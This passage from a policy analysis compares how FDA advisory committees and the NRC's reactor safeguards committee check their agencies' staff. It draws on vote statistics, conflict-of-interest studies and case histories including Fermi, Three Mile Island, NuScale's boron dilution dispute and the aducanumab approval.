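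Other counts mostly fall in the same range. An earlier study that Daval and colleagues cite found 28% disagreement on new drugs from 1997 to 2006. Chaudhry, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Temporary FDA Advisory Committee Members, Recommendations, and Agency Actions, 2017-2021*, found 85% agreement within a year at 88 drug meetings, or 88% if the three tied votes, which they scored as disagreements, are excluded. Pink Sheet's *Advisory Committee Disagreement With US FDA On Approval Decisions* reports a consultancy's finding that agreement has risen since 2015 and that the FDA approved only six products despite a negative vote from 2017 through 2022. Daval and colleagues saw no such trend, but agreement in their data was lowest in 2014, so a count that starts around then will tend to show a rise.

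### What a high rate of agreement can mean

Some agreement would occur by chance. By November 2022, the committees in Daval and colleagues' sample had favored 71% of new drugs and the FDA had approved 78%. Two bodies that decided independently at those rates would agree on 62% of drugs, because both usually favor approval. The committees and the FDA actually agreed on 88%, so they must be responding to the same evidence or to each other.

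The advisers voted against 30% of the new drugs, which suggests that staff had not resolved all the weak points before the meeting. The advisers didn't necessarily disagree with the staff, whose briefing documents may have been just as critical. Good staff work could consist of finding the problems and explaining them to a committee that then agrees.

The advisers may also defer to the staff or to one another. Ma, Singh and colleagues, in *FDA Advisory Committee Outcomes*, looked at 63 votes on new drugs from 2001 to 2010 and found that in 87% of them at least two thirds of the members voted the same way. They suggest that the members either knew their field well enough to see a clear answer or followed a few influential colleagues, which was easier because most committees voted aloud. Canen and Iaryczower (2024) built a statistical model of FDA committees from meeting transcripts and found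 that deliberation makes their decisions significantly more accurate. That is evidence against herding as the main explanation, although the estimate depends on their model and does not show whether the discussion starts from the staff's view of the drug.

Zhang and colleagues found that the FDA departed from the advice more often when the committee was divided. A divided vote usually means a close case, where two reasonable bodies will often disagree. It also makes the advice harder to defend politically if the agency follows it, and less embarrassing to reject.

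Finally, the FDA may send its committees only certain kinds of case. Ma and colleagues argued that it wasn't choosing drugs that were obvious approvals or refusals, because committees endorsed 78% of the drugs they voted on and the agency approved about 75% of applications. This is weak evidence, since the agency could have sent only difficult cases, or a mixture of easy approvals and easy refusals, and still produced a similar average. Agreement also stayed roughly constant while the number of meetings fell by more than half, so the agreement rate is little help in working out which cases the agency stopped sending.

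The FDA also has some influence over who votes, because it adds temporary members to a committee for particular meetings. Chaudhry and colleagues found that these temporary members made up half of the participants. At seven meetings, most permanent members opposed a drug or a new use that the FDA then approved, while most temporary members agreed with the agency; the reverse happened at one meeting.

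The FDA picks temporary members for their knowledge of the subject, and specialists in a disease may see more value in a new treatment than other physicians do. An agency could also get a favorable vote by choosing sympathetic temporary members. Over all 88 meetings, the difference between temporary and standing members' rates of agreement with the agency was small enough to be due to chance.

### The staff's own view

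These counts can record a second tier's success as agreement. Suppose the FDA's staff accept a weak trial and plan to recommend approval, but the advisory committee votes no and the agency's managers refuse the drug on its advice. The committee has caught the staff being too lenient, but the statistics count the case only as the FDA following its advisers.

Conversely, the statistics can show a disagreement when the two tiers agreed, if the staff and the committee both oppose a drug and a senior official approves it anyway. Something like this happened in 2016 with eteplirsen, a drug for muscular dystrophy. The director of the FDA's drug center overruled her own reviewers after a negative committee vote, according to *Factors influencing FDA drug approval decisions beyond clinical trial evidence* (Forrest, Lodge and colleagues, 2026).

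The vote counts set an upper limit on how often a panel stopped a drug that the staff were ready to approve and kept it off the market for at least a year. Any such case must be among the 58 in which the committee voted no and the FDA had still not approved the drug a year later. Those were 27% of the new drugs in the study by Daval and colleagues. The true share could be as low as zero, because the staff may have opposed all 58 drugs themselves. The limit does not cover smaller corrections, such as a stronger warning on a drug that the committee supported.

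Forrest and colleagues reviewed 15 studies of what influences FDA approvals apart from clinical evidence. They point out that the FDA and its advisers can agree closely even if votes have no effect on decisions, and they identify only one study designed to estimate that effect. That study, Lavertu and Weimer's *Federal Advisory Committees, Policy Expertise, and the Approval of Drugs* (2011), used drug and device approvals from 1997 to 2006. When a larger share of committee members voted yes, the FDA was more likely to approve the product and did so sooner.

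Lavertu and Weimer took account of other influences, which Forrest and colleagues say include a drug's novelty, priority status, media attention and interest groups. That list does not include the staff's recommendation before the meeting. If two drugs are equally novel and well publicized, the one with the better trial will probably get more votes and a faster approval even if the FDA ignores the committee. To separate the committee's influence from the drug's merits, a researcher would need to know the staff's intentions before the vote.

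MacGregor, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Disagreements Within the US Food and Drug Administration*, come closer to recording the staff's position. They read the internal reviews that the FDA published for all 174 novel drugs it approved from 2011 through 2015. Reviewers or managers had disagreed about 42 of the drugs, including 12 where they disagreed about whether to approve the drug.

Most of the opposition came from people who had worked on the data. Medical reviewers opposed approval five times, cross-disciplinary team leaders four times, statisticians three times, division directors once and office directors never. This pattern is partly due to how the sample was selected. The FDA publishes these packages only for drugs it approves, so cases in which the opponents prevailed are missing.

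The FDA required further study or a special risk-management plan for 11 of the 12 drugs. This could be ordinary caution or accommodation, as with the questions that the NRC postponed on the Kemmerer reactor.

MacGregor and colleagues didn't check whether a committee had considered these drugs, but other lists show some overlap. Daval and colleagues report that cangrelor and flibanserin each received an unfavorable vote before a favorable one. RAPS, a society for regulatory professionals, lists panobinostat among drugs approved after negative votes. So for at least three of the 12 drugs, both an outside committee and someone inside the agency had doubts. We would expect this overlap if panels catch accommodation, but also if the FDA sent drugs to committees because its reviewers were already arguing about them.

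Even this source may become less useful. The FDA has moved toward publishing a single integrated review instead of a separate one from each discipline. MacGregor and colleagues questioned whether the agency would continue to disclose internal disagreements.

### Advisers with ties to the applicant

If ties to the applicant make panelists less likely to object, as the economic models predict, the effect should show up in FDA votes. *Financial Conflict of Interest Disclosure*, a 2006 article in *JAMA*, found only a weak relationship between members' conflicts and their votes. Each additional member with a conflict was associated with a 10% greater likelihood that the meeting would favor the drug (quoted in Gaffney 2015, *Conflicts of Interest on FDA's Advisory Committees Don't Matter Much, Paper Finds*).

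In the largest study of individual votes, *Revisiting financial conflicts of interest in FDA advisory committees*, Pham-Kanter (2014) analyzed 15,739 votes by 1,379 members from 1997 through 2011. Members whose only financial ties were to the company seeking approval had about 1.5 times the odds of voting in its favor as members with no ties. Members who sat on an advisory board for that company alone had about five times the odds of members with no ties. If members with no ties voted in favor 70% of the time, the other two groups would do so about 78% and 92% of the time.

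Members with ties to both the company and its competitors voted much like members with no ties. Their interests may have offset each other, or they may have been prominent experts whom every company wanted to hire. Either way, a rule that treats all financial ties alike would exclude many people whose votes show no measurable bias.

Biased votes do not necessarily change the result of a meeting. Gaffney describes a study by Joseph Golek and James Cooper of George Mason University, who compared committee votes with what investors had expected. Committees with members who had conflicts of interest made up most of the sample but produced only 42% of the favorable votes that investors had not expected. Golek and Cooper concluded that conflicts rarely affect a committee's decision.

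The market is a doubtful benchmark here because the FDA publishes conflict-of-interest waivers before a meeting. Investors could have allowed for a predictable bias, so a biased vote would not surprise them. Golek and Cooper also found that the overall approval rates of committees and the FDA were similar, but they did not check whether the two had approved the same drugs. Zhang and colleagues found no link between members' conflicts and disagreement with the agency. That doesn't rule out bias either, because there would be no disagreement if the FDA followed a biased committee's advice.

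Most of this research concerns votes cast before the FDA cut back on waivers. According to *FDA Advisory Committees* (2026), a report by Congress's audit office, the GAO, members with waivers made up between zero and almost 4% of participants each year from 2015 through 2024. For 17 meetings on opioids and other painkillers between 2018 and 2025, the agency issued 496 invitations, and the review of conflicts led to 15 recusals and one waiver. The FDA withdrew its guidance on judging financial conflicts in 2019 and had not replaced it by March 2026, so outsiders can see who was excluded but not how the agency decided.

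Waivers also miss indirect ties. Kanter and Mankowitz (2026), in *Prevalence of ties to industry-funded organizations among patient and consumer representatives*, studied 234 voting meetings from 2013 through 2022. At 38%, a patient or consumer representative was active in an advocacy group that received money from drug companies. At 11%, the group's donors included the company whose drug was under review. Kanter and Mankowitz did not test whether these ties affected votes. These representatives usually hold only two seats on a committee, so their votes would matter mainly in close decisions.

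### The missing count for reactors

There appears to be no comparable count of how often the ACRS disagrees with the NRC's staff. *Improving the Effectiveness and Efficiency of the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards* (Emche, Greenwald and colleagues, 2023) relied on interviews with more than 35 people, including committee members, former commissioners and former staff. The interviewees overwhelmingly thought the committee could be valuable, and a majority wanted it to review less. These are opinions about the committee's usefulness, and many of the people who gave them had been on one side of its arguments with the staff.

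The NRC once had something closer to a count. In 1996 the commissioners asked for criteria the committee could use to assess its own performance. By 1999 the committee's office was sending them tables that evaluated the effectiveness of individual letters, according to a memorandum to the commissioners from the NRC. In *Commissioner Diaz's Comments on COMSECY-99-018* (1999), Diaz called the table of letters "a particularly valuable tool" and objected to losing any of the information. But these were self-assessments, and a letter can be effective even if it expresses no disagreement.

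The records needed for a proper count exist. The NRC has published the committee's reports in a series dating from September 1957, and its website pairs letters with the dates of the staff's replies. NRC's *Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards (ACRS) 2011 Letter Reports* includes a letter in which the committee answered the staff's reply to its earlier recommendations on a technical report. NRC's *Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards (ACRS) 2012 Letter Reports* lists two more such answers, both from the same December. These second-round letters are a good place to look for disagreements that the first exchange did not settle, though some may only accept the staff's reply.

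A useful count would have to treat each recommendation separately. The committee's letter on Kemmerer supported the permit but also listed eight areas of concern, so a yes-or-no count would record only agreement. For each recommendation, a researcher would compare the committee's position with the staff's draft safety evaluation and note whether the committee wanted a stricter or looser condition. The final evaluation and the staff's reply would then show whether anything changed. Because the ACRS reviews the staff's written conclusions, this count would directly measure the difference between the two tiers, which the FDA studies can't do.

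To find accommodation, the researcher would also have to compare the committee's objections with requests the staff had dropped, using the staff's earlier questions and audit reports. Two people should classify the cases independently, without knowing how the plant later performed.

A count based only on letters would also miss concessions that the staff make in subcommittee meetings, before the full committee writes anything. Emche and colleagues put the number of these meetings at about 50 a year, so a first count would probably have to sample them, perhaps only those on new reactor designs.

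## Nuclear case histories: what the reactor committee caught and missed

The papers from a single review can sometimes show whether a panel changed what the staff had agreed to, which vote counts can't. Reactor reviews produce dated drafts, letters and transcripts, and occasionally a written dissent. For each of four cases, from a fast reactor in 1956 to a molten-salt reactor in 2024, this section covers what the staff had accepted, what the ACRS said about it, what changed, and whether it would have changed anyway.

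### Fermi, 1956

In January 1956 the Power Reactor Development Company, a group of utilities that included Detroit Edison, asked the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) for permission to build a fast breeder reactor at Lagoona Beach, Michigan. The reactor, named after the physicist Enrico Fermi, would use liquid sodium as coolant. The nearest precedent was a small experimental reactor called EBR-I, and part of its core had melted the previous November. According to *Controlling the Atom* (Mazuzan and Walker, 1984), a history written for the NRC, the fuel rods bent as they heated up during a test with reduced coolant flow, which sped up the chain reaction when it should have slowed. An operator misunderstood an order and used the slower of two shutdown mechanisms, and the incident was over within two seconds.

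In its letter of June 6, the committee said it knew of nothing that showed the new reactor to be unsafe, but had "insufficient information" to be sure it could run at that site without danger to the public. The members doubted that anyone could finish the necessary experiments before the company's planned operating date unless the AEC expanded its own research. They particularly wanted results from EBR-II, a larger experimental reactor still in design. They agreed on the letter, but Harvey Brooks, who led the subcommittee on fast reactors, told the staff he was about 95% confident that the experiments would settle the matter, while some colleagues were only 50% confident.

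Harold Price, whose division handled the application, told the commissioners that everyone agreed on the safety problems and disagreed only about how likely the company was to solve them. He recommended a construction permit on the condition that the company solve the problems before operating the reactor. More than a month before the committee met on the application, the company had already scheduled the groundbreaking for August 8. In late June, the AEC's chairman, Lewis Strauss, told a House subcommittee that he would attend. The commissioners approved the permit on August 1 by three votes to one, and the AEC issued it three days later.

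Strauss's promise suggests pressure at the top of the agency to finish, but there is little evidence that the staff gave in to it, and they agreed with the committee's optimists. Rogers McCullough, the committee's chairman, told his colleagues a week after the vote that he didn't think the AEC had gone against their advice. By then the company had amended its application to include many of the tests the committee wanted. The company would probably have added some of them without the letter, since its officials had already agreed in March that they needed much more experimental work.

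The letter became public almost by accident, after Thomas Murray, the commissioner who later voted against the permit, read its conclusions to the House subcommittee on June 29 to support a request for more research money. Senator Clinton Anderson, who chaired the congressional Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, asked for the full text. The AEC sent it with a request to keep it "administratively confidential", and the Joint Committee returned it. The AEC also refused to give the letter to the governor of Michigan, who had to rely on Anderson's account of the committee's doubts, even though Price had given the applicant company a copy in mid-June. The AEC released the letter in October, after three labor unions had petitioned for a hearing, and conceded that asking for confidentiality had been a mistake.

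Price had defended secrecy by arguing that the letter was one step in a negotiation. He told the commissioners how the staff and the committee handled disagreements: "We work them out until they are satisfied and we are satisfied." Engineers often settle differences this way. But the staff could also wear the committee down in private, much as an applicant can wear down the staff, and nobody outside would know what the committee had first asked for.

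In 1957 Congress made the committee's review of reactor applications compulsory and its reports public. Bowen, Ponangi and Meserve (2026), in *Improving the Efficiency of NRC Power Reactor Licensing*, note that insurers and reactor manufacturers had testified to the committee's value. The AEC read the new law as requiring review of every amendment to a permit or license, and in 1962 Congress limited the requirement to amendments that the agency chose to refer. Anderson and his allies were already fighting Strauss over whether the government or private companies should build reactors, so they might have reformed licensing even without the Fermi dispute. But the publication rule addresses that dispute so directly that Congress probably would not have written it otherwise.

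In October 1966 a loose piece of zirconium blocked the flow of sodium in the reactor, and some of the fuel melted, but no one was harmed. Brooks had warned ten years earlier that the surprises in a new kind of reactor could be "matters of apparently trivial detail". He gave this as a reason to build a prototype first, since a list of known questions would not reveal such details.

### Three Mile Island, 1979

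On March 28, 1979, a relief valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania and let cooling water escape. The water gauge for the pressurizer, a tank that keeps the cooling system under pressure, showed plenty of water, so the operators cut back the emergency pumps. The top of the core boiled dry and about half the fuel melted.

Carlyle Michelson had described this problem about eighteen months earlier. He was an engineer at the Tennessee Valley Authority, a government-owned power company, and a consultant to the ACRS. The NRC's staff, like most of the industry, had concentrated on large pipe breaks and assumed that a plant able to survive those could cope with small ones. Michelson studied very small leaks in reactors made by Babcock & Wilcox, which also made the reactors at Three Mile Island. He found that the pressurizer could fill with water while steam collected elsewhere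 in the system. An operator who trusted the gauge might therefore turn off the pumps too early.

Michelson gave a handwritten draft to Jesse Ebersole, a committee member who had worked with him in Tennessee. Ebersole used it to raise the question of misleading water levels during the committee's review of Pebble Springs, a Babcock & Wilcox plant planned for Oregon. He also passed the draft to Sanford Israel, an NRC staff reviewer, who wrote a memo warning that operators might wrongly shut off the water because of the pressurizer reading. Israel's branch chief, Thomas Novak, signed the memo in January 1978.

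The warning was lost at this point. Novak's memo went to colleagues who reviewed applications for new reactors, but nobody sent it to the plants already running. The Pebble Springs question produced a written answer about a plant the utility never built. The Tennessee Valley Authority sent Michelson's finished report to Babcock & Wilcox in spring 1978, but the company didn't reply until early 1979.

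At least one person in each tier had understood the danger, so this was neither accommodation nor a shared blind spot. The committee never wrote to the Commission about Ebersole's concern. A letter would have put the question on the public record and in front of officials with authority over operating plants, though it might still have made no difference. Operators at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio had made the same mistake in September 1977, at low power and without damage. An engineer at Babcock & Wilcox had urged his company to warn its customers, but it still hadn't done so by the time of the accident.

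### NuScale, 2020: how pure water could restart a reactor

At the end of 2016 NuScale Power applied for certification of a plant with up to twelve small reactors, each inside its own steel containment vessel and mostly underwater in a shared pool. The reactors need no pumps to circulate their coolant. Water heated in the core rises through a central chimney, the riser, spills over the top, and transfers its heat to the steam generators. It then sinks back to the core through the downcomer, the ring-shaped space around the riser. Boron dissolved in the water absorbs neutrons and helps limit the chain reaction.

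Boiling separates boron from water, because steam carries almost none of it. In some accidents the water level falls below the top of the riser and the normal circulation stops. Steam from the hot core then condenses on cold surfaces and collects as water in the downcomer. According to the committee's final letter on the design, *Report on the Safety Aspects of the NuScale Small Modular Reactor* (2020), boron builds up in the hot regions and is diluted in the cold ones. The reactor can stay shut down in this state for a long time. But if something pushes the nearly pure water from the downcomer into the core, the chain reaction can restart quickly enough to damage the fuel.

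The emergency cooling system adds to the pure water. It consists of five valves that open without electricity. Steam escapes through the upper valves into the containment vessel, condenses on its cold wall, and returns as water to the downcomer through the lower valves.

### Who noticed the problem first

NRC staff were the first to ask about diluted water. In its original report on long-term cooling, NuScale said it did not need to show that the core would stay shut down, because nothing could push a large volume of diluted water into it. The staff objected in a formal question that such water could come back from the containment through the lower valves. Filings on the NRC's docket show that NuScale answered in September 2018, again in July 2019, and a third time that November with a complete replacement. In the last answer, NuScale concluded that the core would keep at least its initial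 concentration of boron for 72 hours.

The staff had asked mainly about the core after the emergency valves opened. But pure water can also build up in the downcomer before they open, while a separate system slowly cools the reactor through the steam generators. In a list of questions from April 2020, NRC staff acknowledged that the earlier justification had not dealt with this.

The committee raised the boron dilution problem in February 2020. The best evidence comes from two people at the NRC who later disagreed about almost everything else in the case. Lu (2020), in *Evaluation of NuScale Post ECCS Actuation Boron Dilution Events*, wrote that NuScale had changed the design in response to the committee's comments on February 18. The official who answered Lu wrote in the NRC's *Supervisor's evaluation* that NuScale had filed an internal report on its error on February 27, after committee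 meetings that had noted the dilution of the downcomer. A committee member also claimed the credit before the commissioners in June 2023, according to an NRC transcript, but that is weaker evidence because it is the committee's own account.

NuScale added holes to the riser, so that water containing boron could flow into the downcomer, and changed the conditions that trigger emergency cooling. Greentech Media's *NuScale Faces Questions on Nuclear Reactor Safety and Financing Its First Project* reports that in April committee member Jose March-Leuba objected that the new design needed ten valves to work without fail. In a June letter, the committee said it could not reach a final conclusion on the design's safety until NuScale resolved the issue. The company replied that the low boron levels came from an extremely conservative analysis and did not reflect what would happen in practice.

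By July the committee accepted that the holes solved the problem during slow cooling. But once the emergency valves open, the water level falls below the holes, and the holes stop working. In its final report, the committee estimated that the water in the downcomer could then lose enough boron within a few hours to allow the chain reaction to restart.

Without the committee, the staff would probably not have obtained the redesign before certification. They had pressed NuScale about diluted water for more than a year but had accepted an incomplete justification. They seem to have made an ordinary error by concentrating on the part of the problem they had first asked about. There is no sign in the documents that they accepted the justification to please NuScale or to meet a deadline.

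### A dissent inside the staff

At a meeting on June 3, 2020, the committee asked what would happen if the operators tried to bring the reactor back to normal after emergency cooling had begun. They would have to add water, which could push the diluted water into the core. Shanlai Lu, an engineer in the NRC's safety systems division, wrote that this question led him to begin his own evaluation. In July he filed a non-concurrence against several sections of the safety evaluation. NRC staff use this procedure when they refuse to endorse a document.

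Lu's preliminary calculations covered three ways of adding water. The worst was spraying cold water into the pressurizer. The spray would lower the pressure, and diluted water would replace all the water in the core within a minute. Engineers measure the resulting push to the chain reaction in dollars, and Lu estimated it at 21 dollars. At one dollar, the power rises too fast for anyone to control.

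He put the chance of core damage at between about 1 in 30,000 and 1 in 3 million per year, but the upper end is hard to reproduce. He assumed at least a 1 in 1,000 yearly chance of an accident that starts emergency cooling. There is enough boron for dilution to matter during a third of the fuel cycle, and he put the chance of an operator error at between 1 in 100 and 1 in 1,000. Multiplying these figures gives between 1 in 300,000 and 1 in 3 million. To reach 1 in 30,000, the yearly chance of an accident that starts emergency cooling would have to be 1 in 100.

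The supervisor agreed that the boron in the downcomer would become diluted but did not think this should delay the evaluation. He or she argued that starting the extra systems would take several deliberate steps, and that the plant's procedures would not tell operators to take them when it was unsafe. The standard accident analysis therefore did not have to include operators starting the systems by mistake, which belonged in the separate risk assessment. The NRC's research office had found that one kind of injection could cause a very fast power surge, but only in highly unlikely circumstances. The main weakness of this reply is that it relied on procedures nobody had written yet. The committee also noted that operators would have no way to measure where the boron was.

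In one part of the exchange, Lu came close to accusing the staff of accommodating NuScale, writing that they had relaxed their requirements for very small leaks because the company argued that operators could add boron. The supervisor denied this, saying the staff had rejected that argument and made NuScale analyze the leaks without any help from operators. In their own analysis, the staff found one case in which the water dropped below the riser holes too early. They accepted it by leaving out the usual assumption that one control rod is stuck, on the grounds that the case already combined several worst-case conditions. This was a concession, and an outsider can't tell whether the staff would have made it for an applicant they didn't know.

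Lu wanted another design change and suggested a passive device that would add boron automatically. He thought NuScale could include it without delaying the review.

### Why the committee endorsed the design anyway

On July 29, the committee recommended that the NRC issue the safety evaluation and certify the design. It found reasonable assurance that companies could build and operate the reactor without undue risk. In the same letter, it said it could not yet confidently confirm NuScale's very low risk figures, mainly because the risk assessment did not properly include boron dilution. The staff had decided that the assessment needed no update on this point, but the committee did not completely agree.

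The members could hold both positions because certification does not permit anyone to build a plant. A company that wants to build one needs a combined license, and the committee expected that applicant to work out how operators could recover safely. The committee asked to see the result, along with tests of the emergency valves and a new risk assessment. This protection was limited because certification normally settles design questions for later applicants. The staff had proposed three exceptions, including the strength of the steam generator tubes, but not boron dilution.

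The members also disagreed among themselves. Some thought NuScale should have finished validating its steam generators first. Others objected to an exemption for a different kind of restart, in which a cold reactor with one control rod stuck could return to at most 2% of full power. Most members accepted the exemption because the risk was low, but all agreed that it should not set a precedent.

The staff answered on August 25. They agreed that the final evaluation should go ahead, according to World Nuclear News' *NRC nears completion of NuScale SMR design review* (2020), and the NRC approved the design in September. But the dispute about boron continued. In a separate memo, *Boron Dilution Events in the NuScale Power Module*, March-Leuba (2020) complained that the staff's answer relied on two research papers that the staff had not covered in detail in their evaluation or in their presentations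 to the committee.

He described three sequences that he believed nobody had fully analyzed:

- Adding water through the containment could restart the reactor. The bubbles from renewed boiling would raise the water over the top of the riser and restart the circulation, which would draw in more diluted water.
- The reactor might stay shut down at first, but the returning circulation could later sweep the remaining pure water into the core.
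- Adding borated water only to the riser could leave pure water among the steam generator tubes until circulation resumed.

March-Leuba thought it reasonable to wait for the design of the rest of the plant, but he wanted the applicant and the staff to examine these risks thoroughly before any combined license was issued.

On November 4, the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards (2020) told the NRC's executive director that it disagreed with the staff's response to three of its recommendations. It planned to return to the subject when someone applied for a license, and it asked for no reply. The committee had caused one redesign but then failed to persuade the staff on its other objections, which stayed on the public record without affecting the approval.

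In 2022 NuScale applied for approval of a more powerful version. Documents held by the NRC describe a supplemental boron feature for this version that includes pellets of boron oxide, much like the device Lu had proposed. Bowen and colleagues report that the committee found that its concerns about dilution had been addressed and recommended approval. NuScale may have taken the idea from Lu, from the committee's objections or from its own engineers. Even if the idea came from Lu, the committee contributed to it, because its question in June had prompted his work. The case fits Bunn's suggestion that a second reviewer can embolden the first.

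### Hermes 2, 2024

Hermes 2 is Kairos Power's project for two test reactors in Tennessee that use molten fluoride salt as a coolant. Hot salt can corrode metal. Bowen and colleagues report that the committee recommended the construction permits without any change to the staff's safety evaluation, and left questions about the reactors' new features for the operating license. Any point about corrosion in the committee's letter was therefore a question for the operating license and did not correct anything the staff had accepted. There is little support, then, for the claim by members of Congress that the committee caught a corrosion problem in the design.

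The dates are consistent with this. On June 28, 2024, the staff sent the committee an advanced version of the evaluation that managers and lawyers had already reviewed (Santos, 2024, *Advanced Safety Evaluation for Hermes 2*). The committee's letter followed on July 17 and the final evaluation on July 19 (NRC, *Construction Permit Application Review Documents for Hermes 2*).

The committee could have influenced the staff earlier, since it received draft chapters in April and held three subcommittee meetings totaling about 19 hours. But the staff were already examining the most likely source of new corrosion questions, the salt loops that Hermes 2 has and the first Hermes design lacked. Santos (2024) explained in *Preliminary Chapter of Hermes 2 SE to ACRS* that the staff had evaluated these loops from scratch. The staff and the committee had also both dealt with the coolant before. The NRC's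 *ACRS 2020 Letter Reports* lists a June 2020 committee letter on the staff's evaluation of Kairos's salt.

Corrosion is also one of the best-known problems with molten-salt reactors, so the staff would probably have looked into it without prompting. Pallone (2026), in *Opening Statement as Prepared for Delivery*, defended the committee before a House hearing but mentioned neither Hermes 2 nor corrosion. Hermes 2 shouldn't count as a catch unless a transcript shows that a member raised something the staff had overlooked.

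### What case histories leave out

Well-documented cases are atypical. People remember Fermi because senators were already fighting the AEC's chairman, and the NuScale file is unusually full because an engineer refused to endorse his colleagues' work. Most reviews produce much less. Bowen and colleagues looked at the six early site permits the NRC has issued since 2000, which approve a location before a company applies to build there. The committee recommended action on one, Grand Gulf in Mississippi, where it wanted the staff to say more about explosions from accidents on the river. The staff then asked the applicant for more analysis.

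The same report lists some older successes. In 1959 the committee would not call a reactor at Piqua, Ohio, safe without a stronger containment, and the applicant agreed to provide one. In 1964 its concerns about Connecticut Yankee led to design changes that stopped large reactors from ejecting their control rods. Bowen and two colleagues, including former NRC chair Meserve, chose these as notable examples. They show that the committee can matter, but not how often it does. The committee calculated that the NRC fully implemented, or would implement, about 85% of its recommendations in fiscal 2023, and the rest in part. Many of these could have been small requests that the staff were happy to grant.

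Recent evidence is even harder to trace to particular reviews. In the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards' letter *Lessons Learned from ACRS Reviews of New Reactor Applications* (2026), the members criticize some applicants for changing or deleting basic design criteria without enough justification, which they say could make accidents more likely. Any such changes that the staff accepted could be the concessions a second tier is meant to catch, but the letter doesn't identify the applicants or the staff evaluations. David Petti, the committee's vice chairman, told the commissioners that it had left the names out "to both protect the innocent and the guilty", according to the NRC's *Meeting with Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards* (2026).

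Shared misses are even harder to find, because a committee that overlooks something has no reason to write a letter about it. Michelson's warning came to light only because investigators looked for it after an accident. NuScale may be another example. In its 2020 report, the committee accepted that an earthquake analysis gave confidence that the plant had some margin. That same year, a senior structural engineer at the NRC raised serious concerns about the design's resistance to earthquakes, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *The NRC Must Act to Ensure the NuScale Reactor Building Will Not* (2022). The group, which often criticizes the nuclear industry, sided with the engineer. The NRC did not release the documents until April 2022, more than a year after it had approved the design. If the engineer was right, both tiers had accepted too little evidence, and the public could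 not have learned this from the committee's favorable letter.

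## Drug case histories: advice taken, ignored and overruled

In the reactor cases, the committee questioned what the NRC's staff had accepted, but in some of the best-known drug disputes, FDA reviewers objected to a drug and officials above them approved it. This happened with aducanumab, for Alzheimer's disease, and with eteplirsen and Elevidys, for Duchenne muscular dystrophy, an inherited and eventually fatal muscle-wasting disease. An advisory committee met on each drug, so the three cases test whether a second tier can do anything about concessions made by officials above the staff.

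All three drugs reached the market through accelerated approval. Normally a company has to show that its drug improves how patients feel, function or survive. Under accelerated approval, it can instead show an effect on a surrogate endpoint, such as a protein level or a brain scan, if that effect is "reasonably likely" to predict a benefit. The company then has to confirm the benefit in another trial, often while the drug is on sale. Neither the law nor the FDA defines "reasonably likely" precisely, according to *How FDA Used Its Accelerated Approval Pathway Raised Concerns* (2025), a report by the health department's inspector general (HHS OIG). The official who signs the approval therefore has a lot of discretion.

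### Aducanumab: a year of joint work

In 2015 Biogen began two identical trials of aducanumab, an antibody that clears amyloid plaques, the protein deposits that build up in the brains of people with Alzheimer's. It stopped both in March 2019, after an interim analysis predicted that they would fail. But in later data from one trial, Study 302, patients on the high dose declined 22% less on a dementia scale than patients on placebo, which *FDA-Approved Passive Immunization Treatments Against Aβ in Alzheimer's Disease* describes as a modest benefit. The other trial, Study 301, did not repeat the result.

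In May 2019 Billy Dunn, who ran the FDA's Office of Neuroscience, discussed the stopped trials with Biogen's head of research at a conference in Philadelphia. At a formal meeting in June, the FDA and Biogen agreed to analyze the data in a joint working group. Staff of two House committees later investigated the approval of the drug, which was sold as Aduhelm. In *The High Price of Aduhelm's Approval* (2022), they counted at least 115 meetings, calls and substantive email exchanges between the agency and the company from July 2019 to July 2020, when Biogen completed its application.

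The true total is unknown. The House investigators found no official record of what was said in at least 66 of the calls and emails. An FDA reviewer told them that Biogen had kept the notes of the working group's meetings and emailed them to the agency. HHS OIG found only five meetings from the same year documented in the FDA's administrative file, so there was little written record of how the staff's view had developed.

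The FDA's statisticians took part in the working group at first. In September 2019 their reviewer told an internal meeting that the trials fell short of the legal standard, "substantial evidence of effectiveness". From about October, after the statisticians had raised concerns, the group stopped inviting them. They did not change their view, but colleagues who found the data convincing continued the negotiation with Biogen without them.

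### The shared briefing document

For aducanumab, the FDA and Biogen wrote a joint briefing document instead of the usual two separate ones. The FDA had done this only nine times before, always for cancer drugs, and its cancer office said it would have hesitated to use one if FDA reviewers had disagreed.

Working this way let Biogen see drafts of the FDA's responses to its arguments. In October 2020 the FDA also asked Biogen to move a paragraph the agency had written for its own section into Biogen's. A committee member reading the final version would have thought Biogen wrote it.

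The statisticians first saw the draft joint document at least a month after writing began, and two or three days before their comments were due. That October, Dunn decided that the neurologists and statisticians couldn't resolve their differences without delaying the committee's meeting, and the meeting went ahead. The neurology staff made several changes in response to the statisticians' comments. But when the FDA reviewed its own conduct in May 2021, it found that the document gave the two views unequal weight and leaned toward approval. It concluded that a joint document had been the wrong choice, given the disagreement.

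### Four votes in November 2020

The committee still heard the dissent at its meeting on November 6. The FDA statistician Tristan Massie said there was "no compelling, substantial evidence" that the drug slowed the disease and called for another trial, according to RAPS's *Adcomm gives big thumbs down to aducanumab*. Eleven members then voted on four questions, which are shortened here.

| Question | Yes | No | Uncertain |
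|---|---|---|---|
| Does Study 302, viewed without regard for Study 301, provide strong evidence of effectiveness? | 1 | 8 | 2 |
| Does Study 103, a smaller and earlier trial, provide supportive evidence? | 0 | 7 | 4 |
| Is there strong evidence that the drug affects the underlying disease process, such as amyloid plaques? | 5 | 0 | 6 |
| Taking all the studies together, is it reasonable to treat Study 302 as the primary evidence of effectiveness? | 0 | 10 | 1 |

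Members were first asked to judge the successful trial without regard to the identically designed trial that failed, in a question reproduced in BioSpace's *FDA Advisory Committee Rejects Biogen's Alzheimer's Treatment*. Even then, only one member said yes. BioCentury's *Aducanumab panel criticizes FDA as it rebukes Alzheimer's candidate* (2020) reports that members also accused the FDA of bias in presenting the analyses. A slanted briefing therefore doesn't necessarily mislead a panel, although these members had the unusual advantage of hearing an FDA statistician contradict the agency's presentation.

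### Approval on a different ground

The neuroscience office's clinical lead still favored traditional approval after the votes. In spring 2021 the FDA took the application to an internal council of experts, which gave unfavorable feedback on April 7. The leaders of the FDA's drug center told the House investigators that they turned to accelerated approval only after that meeting. Senior officials supported it on April 26, but the head of biostatistics dissented. The FDA approved the drug on June 7.

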